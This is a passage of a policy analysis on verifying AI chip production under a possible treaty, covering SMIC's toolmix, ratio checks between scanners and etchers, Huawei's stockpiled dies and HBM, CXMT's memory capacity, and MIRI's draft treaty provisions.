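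Export controls would produce a shortage of this kind. According to McGuire, the United States bars its companies from selling any tools to SMIC's advanced fabs or servicing the ones there, while the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict only some tools. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American firms could not supply. A fab that can buy Dutch scanners but not American etchers will tend to have too many scanners for its etchers.

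The shortage may have eased since. Tokyo Electron sells etch and deposition tools. CSIS's sources said that three other Chinese fabs had legally bought the kinds of tools SMIC needed. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One is under American sanctions, and the other can import tools for older chips. Patel and his co-authors doubt that the two keep their work separate.

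Metrology and inspection tools affect yield more than wafer output. CSIS's sources blamed a shortage of these tools for SMIC's slow improvement at 7 nm. Multipatterning makes them more important, because the fab has to check that each exposure lines up with the one before. But like testers in packaging, they are a poor basis for a ceiling, because a fab in a hurry could use them less.

SMIC shows little sign of lacking cleanroom space. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that the company is considering adding equipment at existing fabs, which suggests they have room for it. Zhao's complaint was also about machines that had not arrived. But no public source gives the floor area of SMIC's 7 nm lines, so this explanation is the least certain.

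Because AEI counted every buyer in China, slower scanners, late installation and the use of scanners for other products could explain most of the gap between its figure and SMIC's output. Within SMIC's own advanced fabs, the best-supported explanation is a lack of etch, deposition and measuring tools, though the evidence comes largely from one set of unnamed sources from 2024.

### The case for declaring etch and deposition tools

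If those sources were right, counting SMIC's etch and deposition chambers in 2024 would have given a closer estimate of its 7 nm output than counting its scanners. When a fab has more scanners than its chambers can keep up with, the chambers limit its output.

Etch and deposition tools also cover more production routes, since every route needs them, including those for memory and packaging. A list of immersion scanners would cover SMIC, which an EUV list misses, but would provide little information about TSMC's 3 nm lines. As SMIC moves to finer processes without EUV, its wafers will need more etch and deposition steps. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5–7 nm-class density until at least the end of the decade, because going further would require increasingly complex multipatterning, which lowers throughput and raises costs.

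There are few enough main suppliers that an inspector could check their sales records to see which machines went to which fab, although machines could still be resold. McGuire estimates that the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the US companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) have 80–85% of the world market. He says that companies in the United States and allied countries make all advanced etch and deposition tools.

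These advantages depend partly on SMIC's situation. Its etchers were scarce because the United States restricted sales of American tools more tightly than the Netherlands restricted sales of Dutch ones. An unrestricted chipmaker would buy scanners and chambers in proportion, so each class would give about the same ceiling. Export rules also change from year to year, and SMIC could instead run short of working scanners if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing them. AEI says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep them running without ASML.

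### Thousands of chambers in every kind of fab

In the example above, 12 fine layers alone needed up to 680 chambers. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of process steps. If 300 of them are deposition or etching, the same fab needs about 1,300 chambers to process 50,000 wafers a month. CXMT makes five times as many wafers, and China's mature fabs make many more, so a national declaration would cover many thousands of chambers.

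Cheating is also easier when a fab has many small machines. To hide 5% of the fab's capacity, a state would need to leave 65 chambers out of its declaration, or perhaps 16 machines with four chambers each. Those machines would look much like hundreds of others in the building. With 15 scanners, leaving out one would hide 7% of the total, and an inspector could walk past all of them in an afternoon.

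Wafer output is also harder to estimate from chambers than from scanners. EUV and immersion scanners have published speeds, but the time a wafer spends in an etcher depends on the depth of the cut, the material and the recipe. A deep via takes far longer than a shallow trench, and a thin film for spacers may take minutes to grow. The inspector would have to calculate separate maximum outputs for many types of chamber, using recipes that the fab treats as trade secrets.

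Every fab uses etch and deposition tools. Some advanced machines are specific to fine features, but many of those that make 28 nm chips can also do steps on a 7 nm wafer. Patel and his co-authors note that Chinese firms can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab. A declaration would therefore need to include machines in storage and in mature fabs, and the total would then include the same kind of spare capacity that made scanners look like a poor choice. For SMIC alone, it would cover perhaps ten times as many wafers as its 7 nm lines process.

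Growing capacity is a further problem. Patel and colleagues (2025) expect SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei reports a Chinese target of 100,000 within one to two years. SMIC is also no longer the only company to watch. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, will reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

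### China's own toolmakers

Sales records from the five large toolmakers become less useful as China makes more of its own equipment. According to McGuire, Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023 and 3.2% of the world market, more than double their world share in 2020. Those figures cover all types of tool and are now three years old.

Foreign etching tools are among the easier ones to replace. In 2024, Patel and his co-authors expected AMEC, a Shanghai company, to take the Chinese market for etchers that cut insulating films and copper, whatever Western governments did. At the time, no Chinese company supplied tools for harder types of etching, such as the very cold etching that the newest flash memory needs. Chinese fabs often set up a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that engineers can tune the domestic one to match. Huawei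 has created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and has spent more than $9 billion on tools for its fabs and for reverse engineering.

McGuire's testimony gives a much lower estimate of Chinese ability, that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a process from 2004. But the newspaper article he cites is about a Chinese lithography company. Because a fab can do no better than its weakest tool, the 90 nm limit may reflect Chinese scanners, and it doesn't show that Chinese etchers are equally far behind. Those etchers could already be useful on a 7 nm line with imported scanners.

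If SMIC replaced its missing American etchers with AMEC's, its output could rise while the records of Lam Research and Applied Materials showed no new sales. An inspector would have to ask AMEC for its records, but AMEC is in China, the country whose declaration the inspector would be checking.

Chinese scanners pose the same problem, but probably later. SMIC has tested a Chinese-made immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips and is trying to use it for 7 nm. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims its dry scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines in China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Dry scanners can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. For those, SMIC still depends mostly on immersion scanners from ASML, whose sales records are in the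 Netherlands.

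## A fab that declares only its scanners

Comparing scanners with etchers suggested that SMIC had scanners to spare. The same comparison might also expose a state that hides some of its scanners, because the wafers from hidden scanners need etching too. A fab would look suspicious if it had far more etchers than it needs to etch the wafers from its declared scanners.

### Twelve scanners and 300 etch chambers

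Every figure in this example is illustrative. A fab declares 12 immersion scanners, each of which makes 200 exposures an hour for 80% of a 720-hour month. Together they can make

12 × 200 × 0.8 × 720 = 1,382,400 exposures a month

If each wafer needs 60 exposures, the ceiling is 23,040 wafers. Inspectors then walk through the fab and find 300 etch chambers, each of which can process 12 wafers an hour with the same uptime:

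300 × 12 × 0.8 × 720 = 2,073,600 etch steps a month

If each wafer also needs 60 etch steps, the chambers could handle 34,560 wafers, 50% more than the scanners allow. Keeping all the chambers busy would take 18 scanners, so the state may be hiding six. But if each wafer needs 90 etch steps, the chambers can handle 23,040 wafers, exactly as many as the scanners allow.

Counting more machines won't settle the question, because the counts give only a ratio: the fab can do 1.5 etch steps for every exposure. Different recipes would turn the same machines into different numbers of wafers:

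| Exposures per wafer | Etch steps per wafer | Wafers the scanners allow | Wafers the chambers allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 23,040 | 34,560 |
| 60 | 90 | 23,040 | 23,040 |
| 40 | 60 | 34,560 | 34,560 |
| 52 | 92 | 26,585 | 22,539 |

With 40 exposures and 60 etch steps per wafer, the two classes match again, but the fab makes 50% more wafers than the inspectors calculated, without hiding any scanners. Inspectors therefore can't confirm the ceiling from a match between classes. They need the actual number of exposures on each wafer.

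In the last row, a fab goes from a surplus of etchers to a shortage by changing how it patterns eight layers, without adding or removing any machines. By the simplified step counts for multipatterning at SMIC, moving one layer from four exposures to spacer quadrupling saves one exposure and adds four etch steps. A fab that starts with 60 exposures and 60 etch steps therefore ends up with 52 exposures and 92 etch steps. Relative to its scanners, its 50% surplus of etchers becomes a 15% shortage.

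### Whether the figures are realistic

Public data on real fabs are thin, so researchers who study factory scheduling use model fabs. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes one built to be realistic in scale. It has 366 chambers for dry etching, which uses plasma instead of liquid, and starts 5,100 wafers a week, or about 22,000 a month. That is about 17 chambers for every thousand wafers a month, compared with 13 in the example. The paper could also mean 5,100 wafers for each of the fab's two products, which would halve the 17 to about 8 and put the example between the two readings.

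Sixty exposures is more than the 30 and 44 mask layers of the model's two products, but it fits a 7 nm wafer made without EUV, for which AEI's figures imply roughly 42 to 66 immersion passes. Ninety etch steps may be too few, since 12 layers of spacer quadrupling alone would need 108 on the simplified counts.

Estimates of the total number of steps vary widely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling fab cycle times* gives 600 to 1,000 or more for advanced logic. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) uses another version of the same model fab, in which the ten products take between 242 and 583 steps. An inspector who assumed the wrong product could misjudge the number of steps by more than a factor of two. Slides from the Belgian chip research centre imec, published by the industry association SEMI (2024), show how the number of steps changes from one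 generation of logic to the next, but only in relative values.

An inspector also can't work out the ratio of etching to exposure from the size of a chip's features. According to imec, fabs can reach the same line spacing by several processing routes, and Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* adds that each foundry tends to use different schemes on different layers. The immersion methods described for SMIC range from 1.25 etch steps per exposure (four exposures) to 3 (spacer quadrupling). If inspectors accepted any ratio in that range, a fab with 24 scanners and a true ratio of 1.25 could declare only 10 and pass. The number it could hide is probably smaller in practice, because the coarse layers of a wafer allow less choice.

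New tools could also change the ratio. SemiAnalysis reports that Applied Materials sells Sculpta, a pattern-shaping machine that Applied claims can replace the second exposure and etch in double patterning. It is aimed first at layers printed with EUV. If the claim is true, a fab that buys Sculpta can make more wafers with the same scanners, and a declaration that covers only scanners and etchers might leave the machine out.

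### When there are too few etchers

Suppose the inspectors find 150 chambers instead of 300. At 60 etch steps per wafer, those chambers can handle 17,280 wafers a month, while the scanners still allow 23,040. If the count of chambers is complete, the fab can't exceed the lower figure, and the scanner ceiling is correct but higher than it needs to be.

The chamber count may be incomplete, though. The fab would need only 50 more chambers to use all its scanners, and a state could hide that many or buy them after the inspectors left. A treaty body could use 17,280 as its estimate of current output, but it should keep 23,040 as the ceiling for the coming year, since the state would need more scanners or a different recipe to exceed it.

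A fab can also be short of etchers because of how it uses its scanners. In the model fab, changing the mask in a scanner takes 5 to 20 minutes, while exposing a standard lot of 25 wafers takes only 7.5 minutes at 200 exposures an hour. A fab that made many products and changed masks after every lot would lose between 40% and 73% of its scanner time, and it would have no reason to buy etchers for wafers it could not print. If a government told that fab to make a single AI chip design, it would regain most of the lost time. Its low output would therefore be due to its product mix, which can change much faster than its tool count.

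### Why honest fabs would fail the test

Fabs normally own more etchers than their scanners can keep busy. *Towards a New Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun and Kalir, 2017) explains that scanners are by far the most expensive machines, so fab planners have traditionally made lithography the constraint and bought enough of everything else to keep the scanners working. The model fab follows this rule. Its seven busiest groups of lithography tools run 93% to 98.5% of the time, while its tools for insulating films and for furnace steps average about 83%. If etchers also averaged about 83%, an honest fab would have roughly 11–19% more of them than its scanners require.

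A surplus of 50% is well outside that range and would justify questions. But inspectors who ignored every surplus below 20% would miss two hidden scanners in a fab that declared 12. With a stricter limit, they would accuse many fabs that had followed normal practice.

Some of the surplus may be unusable. Hassoun and Kalir describe how an etch chamber can run certain steps just after maintenance and different ones after more wafers have passed through it. One chamber of a machine may handle transistor gates while the next handles spacers. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) confirms with real factory data that not every tool in a group can run every step, and that speeds differ between tools. Load locks, the small airlocks through which wafers enter a machine's vacuum, can also limit the machine's output, according to *Capacity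 Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry*. If the locks on a four-chamber machine passed only 36 wafers an hour, the machine would process only as many wafers as three of the example's chambers. Restrictions that made the 300 chambers unavailable a third of the time would remove the whole mismatch.

New fabs receive their tools in stages. Etchers may be in place months before the scanners, particularly since ASML's advanced machines take more than a year from order to delivery. A fab waiting for six scanners would therefore look the same as one hiding six. ASML's order book could distinguish the two cases if the missing scanners come from ASML.

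Research lines can also distort the ratio. Hassoun and colleagues note that engineering lots, which fabs run for experiments and not for sale, can be up to a third of the wafers in process. An engineer tuning an etch recipe may put many wafers through the etch chambers for each pass through a scanner.

Another fab may also have printed the wafers. The overhead track between two SMIC buildings could carry wafers to one building for exposure and to the other for etching. Each building would then fail the test, one with too many scanners and the other with too many etchers, even if the state had declared everything. Inspectors would have to count the two buildings' tools together. For export controls, Patel and colleagues go further and recommend treating all fabs in China as interchangeable. A national ratio test would avoid this problem, but it would cover so many products that the expected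 ratio would be a guess.

The test also would not detect a complete hidden fab, because hiding scanners and etchers in the right proportion leaves the ratio at the state's declared fabs unchanged.

### What inspectors would need to know

Treaty proposals have not gone far into checking one class of tool against another. Koopmanschap and Barten group the measures in eight proposals into categories that include fab inspections and production tracking, but none for this kind of check.

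At minimum, the fab would have to declare the exposures per wafer, etch steps per wafer and number of wafers for each product. A busy fab may make many products. The factory data in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* cover more than 100, compared with ten in the model fab. The average ratio between exposures and etch steps would shift whenever the fab changed its product mix. And since the fab would supply the numbers, a state hiding six scanners in the example could declare 90 etch steps per wafer, and the figures would match. Inspectors need some evidence that is hard for the fab to alter.

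Tool logs provide the most information. In SEMI's description of a large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, standard messages report, every minute, about 240 lots finishing a process step, 300 recipe downloads and 600 moves of wafer carriers. Inspectors could add up the completed steps for each type of machine and divide each total by the number of wafers started.

Even SEMI's figures would fail this check. Its fab has 1,500 steps per wafer, and 100,000 wafers a month at 25 to a lot would produce only about 139 finished steps a minute. SEMI's figure of 240 is 73% higher. Test wafers or extra measurements may explain the difference, or the figures may be rough and meant to impress readers. In a real fab, inspectors would have to find the cause of such a gap.

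The fab runs the software that keeps these logs, so it could edit them. Patel and colleagues report that advanced tools also send some operating data back to their makers, but that China's national security laws bar American companies from passing this data to foreign parties. This data is the one record that a Chinese fab doesn't control, and a treaty would have to override such laws to use it.

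Counting wafers on the factory floor is simpler. By Little's law, the number of wafers in process equals the monthly starts multiplied by the months each wafer spends in the fab. If wafers in the example take three months, a fab that starts 23,040 a month holds about 69,000 of them, in roughly 2,800 carriers. A fab that starts 34,560 holds about 104,000, in roughly 4,100 carriers. Inspectors could count carriers without seeing any recipe. But a high count could also mean that the fab is slow or has many experimental lots in storage. An honest fab that starts 23,040 a month would also hold about 104,000 wafers if a third of them were idle experimental ones.

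A fab's use of materials is weaker evidence. An inspector might estimate etch steps from purchases of etching gases, but recipes differ widely in how much gas they use. imec (2025) fed the gas in short pulses and cut the use of carbon tetrafluoride, a common etching gas, by 98% in one process. An inspector who assumed the old recipe would have counted one etch step for every 50 that took place. The light-sensitive coating for lithography may be a better guide, since every exposure needs a fresh coat, although the amount per wafer varies too.

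Machines that work in a fixed proportion to scanners would avoid the recipe problem. Hassoun and Kalir describe the typical arrangement, in which the machine that coats the wafers is physically linked to a scanner. This one-to-one ratio doesn't depend on how the fab patterns its layers. A state hiding a scanner would probably hide the linked machine too, but the two come from different suppliers, so inspectors would have a second set of sales records to compare with the declaration. Inspectors would need to allow for the fabs that keep their coating machines separate.

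Inspectors could confirm the step counts by sampling wafers. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining chips partway through production for a different purpose, to check that they contain the required control mechanisms. A finished chip shows its layers and line spacing, but several recipes can produce the same spacing. Inspectors could record every visit to a scanner and an etcher by following one sealed carrier from start to finish. In the model fab, the product with 632 steps needs 28.7 days even if it never waits for a machine, and SEMI gives four months as the average for its large fab. The check would therefore take at least a month, and the fab could run its simplest recipe while the inspectors watched, so they would have to pick the carrier themselves from wafers already in process.

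Fabs have commercial reasons to refuse most of this. The recipe determines how many chips work, and a competitor who learned it could skip years of experiments. Hassoun and Kalir report that most fabs run detailed simulations of their own factories, but that strict intellectual property rules often keep the results private. Even companies that want to cooperate have this difficulty, and SEMI set up a project at Cornell University to work out how firms could share data between lithography and plasma etching without giving away trade secrets.

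A fab could give inspectors its total etch steps and exposures per wafer without revealing the gases, the timings or the order of the steps. The totals would still give away something about its process, because a high ratio of etch steps to exposures suggests that a fab relies on spacer patterning. Inspectors could limit the leak by keeping the totals confidential and publishing only whether the fab passed.

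## Huawei's Ascend chips and the effect of stockpiles

Even a complete and accurate list of a country's chipmaking machines can lead to a wrong estimate of how many chips it can produce if its companies hold parts that foreign factories made earlier. The Chinese electronics company Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and shipped about 1.3 million of them in 2024 and 2025. TSMC had probably made most of the logic dies in Taiwan, and Samsung had made most of the memory.

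### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei's main chips in those years were the 910B, which has one large logic die and 64 GB of HBM, and the 910C, which joins two such dies and has 128 GB. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. In September 2025 they projected 805,000 for that year, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

While SMIC struggled to start production, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a shell company, Sophgo.

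Huawei's memory came from a rush of purchases. On 2 December 2024, the US government announced controls on advanced HBM sales to China, with full compliance due by the end of the month. Samsung, which had failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers, sold 11.4 million stacks to Chinese customers in total, including 7 million that month. Patel and colleagues estimate China's stock at 13 million stacks, including those from other suppliers and routes, and think most went to Huawei.

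These numbers give a rough answer to how much of 2025's output came from stock. The 653,000 910Cs needed two dies and eight stacks each, and the other 152,000 chips, if all were 910Bs, needed one die and four stacks. Epoch AI assumes that packaging ruins a fifth of the parts, which raises the totals:

| Part | Needed for 2025 | In stock |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1.8 million | 2.0–2.3 million from TSMC, after 2024's production |
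| HBM stacks | 7.3 million | up to 13 million |

Huawei's stored TSMC wafers could have supplied all the logic dies for its 2025 Ascend chips. SMIC also made some dies, so the actual share from the stockpile was lower, but the American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 2025 chips used the stored wafers. Close to 100% of the memory came from stockpiles, because China made almost no HBM.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many stacks Huawei had left. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of them, including losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, or 280,000 after packaging losses.

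### Why Chinese tool counts gave the wrong ceiling

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. If an inspector had counted only the machines for those 5,000 wafers, the estimated ceiling would have been at most 470,000 910Cs a year, using the earlier HBM assumptions of 3,000 GB per ordinary wafer and a trade ratio of 3. Huawei's 2025 chips contained as much memory as 729,000 910Cs, over 50% more than that ceiling. Counting all of CXMT's DRAM machines would have given a ceiling of about 25 million.

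A correct ceiling has to add stocks to production for every type of part:

chips ≤ smallest of (parts made + parts in stock) / parts per chip

A count of the tools that make dies and memory limits only the production of new parts, not the use of stockpiled ones. Chinese companies still had to package their stockpiled dies and memory stacks into finished chips, so a count of their packaging tools would have given a valid ceiling on Ascend output. It may have been the only narrow count that would have done so.

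A worldwide agreement would also have counted the machines at TSMC and Samsung, but for the year in which they made the parts. Memory made in 2024 could still have pushed the output of finished chips in 2025 above a ceiling calculated from 2025's tools.

### The forecast of September 2025

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026 and foreign HBM to run short by the end of 2025. They forecast that SMIC would by then have enough capacity for Huawei, so HBM supply would limit production. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited HBM.

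Their logic figures look optimistic. They wrote that at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies, but only about 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, so even a perfect yield would give 1.6 million. At the 18% yield calculated earlier for SMIC, 20,000 wafers give about 290,000 working dies a month. After packaging losses, a year's output is still enough for 1.4 million 910Cs, about five times as many as CXMT's memory would support, so their conclusion about memory still holds.

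They also pointed to trade talks in which Chinese officials asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or to sell lithography tools. This may mean that China needs HBM most, though negotiators could simply be asking for what they expect to get.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap also identifies HBM as the key bottleneck. However, it takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis and assumes that HBM limits Huawei's output through 2028, so it is not independent confirmation. If logic or packaging turns out to be scarcer, its estimates of Huawei's output are upper bounds.

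Epoch AI worked out which memory could go into which chip in 2026. Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950DT needs modern HBM, and the 950PR seems to use slower memory similar to the LPDDR in phones.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably Chinese LPDDR-type memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM from the stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
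| 950DT | CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. Old stock and earlier smuggling still account for 29% of the chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantities from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

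The result is far above what Patel and colleagues had expected, mainly because of the 950PR. That chip uses slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei sells it for the stage in which a model processes the user's input, which needs more arithmetic and less bandwidth than generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates only 750,000 chips with HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM are also close to the earlier forecast, although each carries 96 GB instead of 128.

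Huawei markets the 950PR's memory as its own HBM but does not say who makes it. Epoch AI thinks the memory is not HBM, because the chip has half the bandwidth of the 910C and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. If Epoch AI is wrong, 750,000 chips with 128 GB each would hold 96 million GB of HBM, more than twice what it thinks was left in Huawei's stockpile. That would suggest a large hidden stock or an unknown supplier.

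### Chinese memory and the comparison with Nvidia

To estimate what Huawei could make without foreign HBM, Epoch AI starts from CXMT's HBM capacity, which it puts at 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip, so a 950DT that ships in December 2026 uses a wafer from July, when capacity was lower. Applying year-end capacity to the whole year and ignoring this lag would make the 2026 estimate four times higher. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, all for Huawei.

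Epoch AI then converts chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's 2026 output comes to 23 million H100 equivalents.

| Year | Huawei's memory | H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
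| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030 | optimistic growth in Chinese DRAM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The smuggling scenario would require more than $40 billion of memory, which Epoch AI calls implausible. The 2030 scenario assumes China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026.

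Memory supply explains less of the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei over time. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028 it has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. Neither computing power nor memory bandwidth accounts for software, where Nvidia has a large lead.

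### CXMT's progress in 2026

Chinese HBM has arrived more slowly than Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips would require. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. XMC had been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but no one had confirmed any production. In Epoch AI's model, XMC supplies about 12% of Huawei's Chinese HBM, so losing its output would matter less than a delay at CXMT.

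The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, said CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production is possible in 2027.

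Wang and colleagues had estimated a similar yield for CXMT's HBM3 in June, with 35% for the wafers and 70% for stacking and packaging, or about 25% overall. They considered stacking the main obstacle because dies crack and warp as the stack gets taller.

CXMT also had little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Like Micron, it earned higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it towards HBM anyway. At the end of 2026, CXMT's total capacity should be about 350,000 wafers a month, nearly 12 times the capacity they expect it to use for HBM.

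CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If the units are wafers, the plant matches the HBM capacity that Wang and colleagues expect. If they are finished stacks, it could supply enough HBM for only 90,000 Ascend 950DT chips a year.

Huawei is also designing memory that might be made with machines missing from a list of HBM tools. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news report based on a conference programme, the new design joins whole wafers directly instead of connecting the layers with through-silicon vias. A declaration limited to via etchers and die bonders would miss the machines that join whole wafers, which Epoch AI lists among the tools that export controls don't cover.

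### Whether logic or memory limits Huawei

AEI calls logic fabrication the most consequential of China's three bottlenecks, ahead of memory and packaging, and the hardest to replicate. It also says in the same paper that China's immersion scanners will "almost certainly" be able to print Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies in 2026. The ranking therefore mostly reflects where export controls have the most lasting effect, and doesn't show that logic limited Huawei's output in 2026.

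The figure of 1.6 million dies is still hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips in 2026. Each chip has two logic dies, so Huawei would need 3 million dies, or about 3.8 million with packaging losses. If Huawei could get only 1.6 million, it could make at most 800,000 chips, plus a few from any remaining TSMC dies.

SMIC probably has the capacity to make more. At the yields calculated for its process, the wafers needed are:

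| Chip | Dies needed, with losses | Working dies per wafer | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2.7 million | 50 | 4,500 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.1 million | 14 | 6,200 |

The roughly 11,000 wafers a month is a quarter of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for SMIC at the end of 2025. Even on Nikkei's lower estimate of under 20,000 for all of China, Huawei would need a little over half. Other chip designers want the same wafers, but Huawei uses some of them for its phones. Patel and colleagues point out that it could stop doing so, since Oppo and Xiaomi can still have phone processors made at TSMC.

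Huawei's design choices suggest that logic dies and memory were both scarce. It most likely chose smaller logic dies for 2026 to get more working ones from SMIC, and it moved half of that year's chips to slower memory. Prices are clearer evidence of a memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to over $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. Reuters attributed the increase to the cost of HBM, which Chinese buyers can now get only through unofficial channels at several times the normal price.

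Leftover parts would be the best evidence of whether memory limits Huawei's output. Memory is the constraint if Huawei has working dies and no memory to put beside them, but not if it has a pile of unused HBM. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would have dies without memory in 2025. Another test will come in 2027 if CXMT's output rises as planned. Huawei's output of 950DTs should then rise at a similar rate, unless logic or packaging is holding it back. The constraint may change by 2028 anyway, because Huawei could put less memory on each chip and would then need more of SMIC's wafers.

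### Declaring parts as well as machines

An agreement that relies on tool counts needs each state to declare the logic dies and memory stacks it holds when the agreement starts. Huawei's leftover 2.8 million stacks would then count as 280,000 possible chips. A stock can be used only once, while machines keep producing, so inspectors should add it to the ceiling for a single year and subtract what the state uses. They would also need to record later imports of parts.

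States should declare purchases from before the agreement took effect, ideally from before talks began. Samsung's 7 million stacks reached China between the announcement of a rule and its enforcement, and Patel and colleagues blame months of public warnings for the rush. Negotiating a treaty would probably take longer, which would leave more time to stockpile. States should also declare earlier purchases of chipmaking tools, because Chinese companies stockpiled them during the delays between American, Japanese and Dutch controls.

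Inspectors would be unlikely to find a hidden stock by searching. An HBM stack of this generation measures roughly 10 by 11 mm and is less than 1 mm thick, so all 13 million would take up about one cubic metre without packing material. But inspectors could add up what TSMC and the three big HBM makers sold to a country, subtract the parts in its declared chips, and ask where the rest are.

There are several ways to defeat that check. Sophgo bought wafers for Huawei under its own name, so sales records have to identify the final user. Patel and colleagues also describe intermediaries that shipped HBM to China attached to non-functional chips. Companies there could then remove the memory and reuse it, so an inventory of only loose stacks would miss it. A state could also falsely report stacks as scrap. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei lost about 1.5 million stacks, enough for another 150,000 910Cs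 if those losses were faked, so inspectors would need to see the broken parts.

Logic dies are more important to list than HBM. As the 950PR shows, a chip designer short of HBM can instead use memory similar to that in phones, which would be impractical to inventory. Ascend logic dies have no other use, and every Ascend chip needs at least one.

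## What treaty drafts and export controls have chosen to list

The published drafts of an AI treaty would put factories and the parts they make under inspection, but they leave the list of chipmaking tools for later. Export controls describe these tools in detail because their purpose is to keep certain buyers from getting them.

### Two treaty drafts

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would ban the largest AI training runs and put AI chips under international monitoring. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of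 Artificial Superintelligence*. Its articles on chip production are almost the same, so the two drafts amount to one proposal.

Monitoring would start when fabs make the logic dies and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, which would give its owner a reason to let them in. A plant that closes or switches to other products would stay under monitoring until inspectors had overseen the change.

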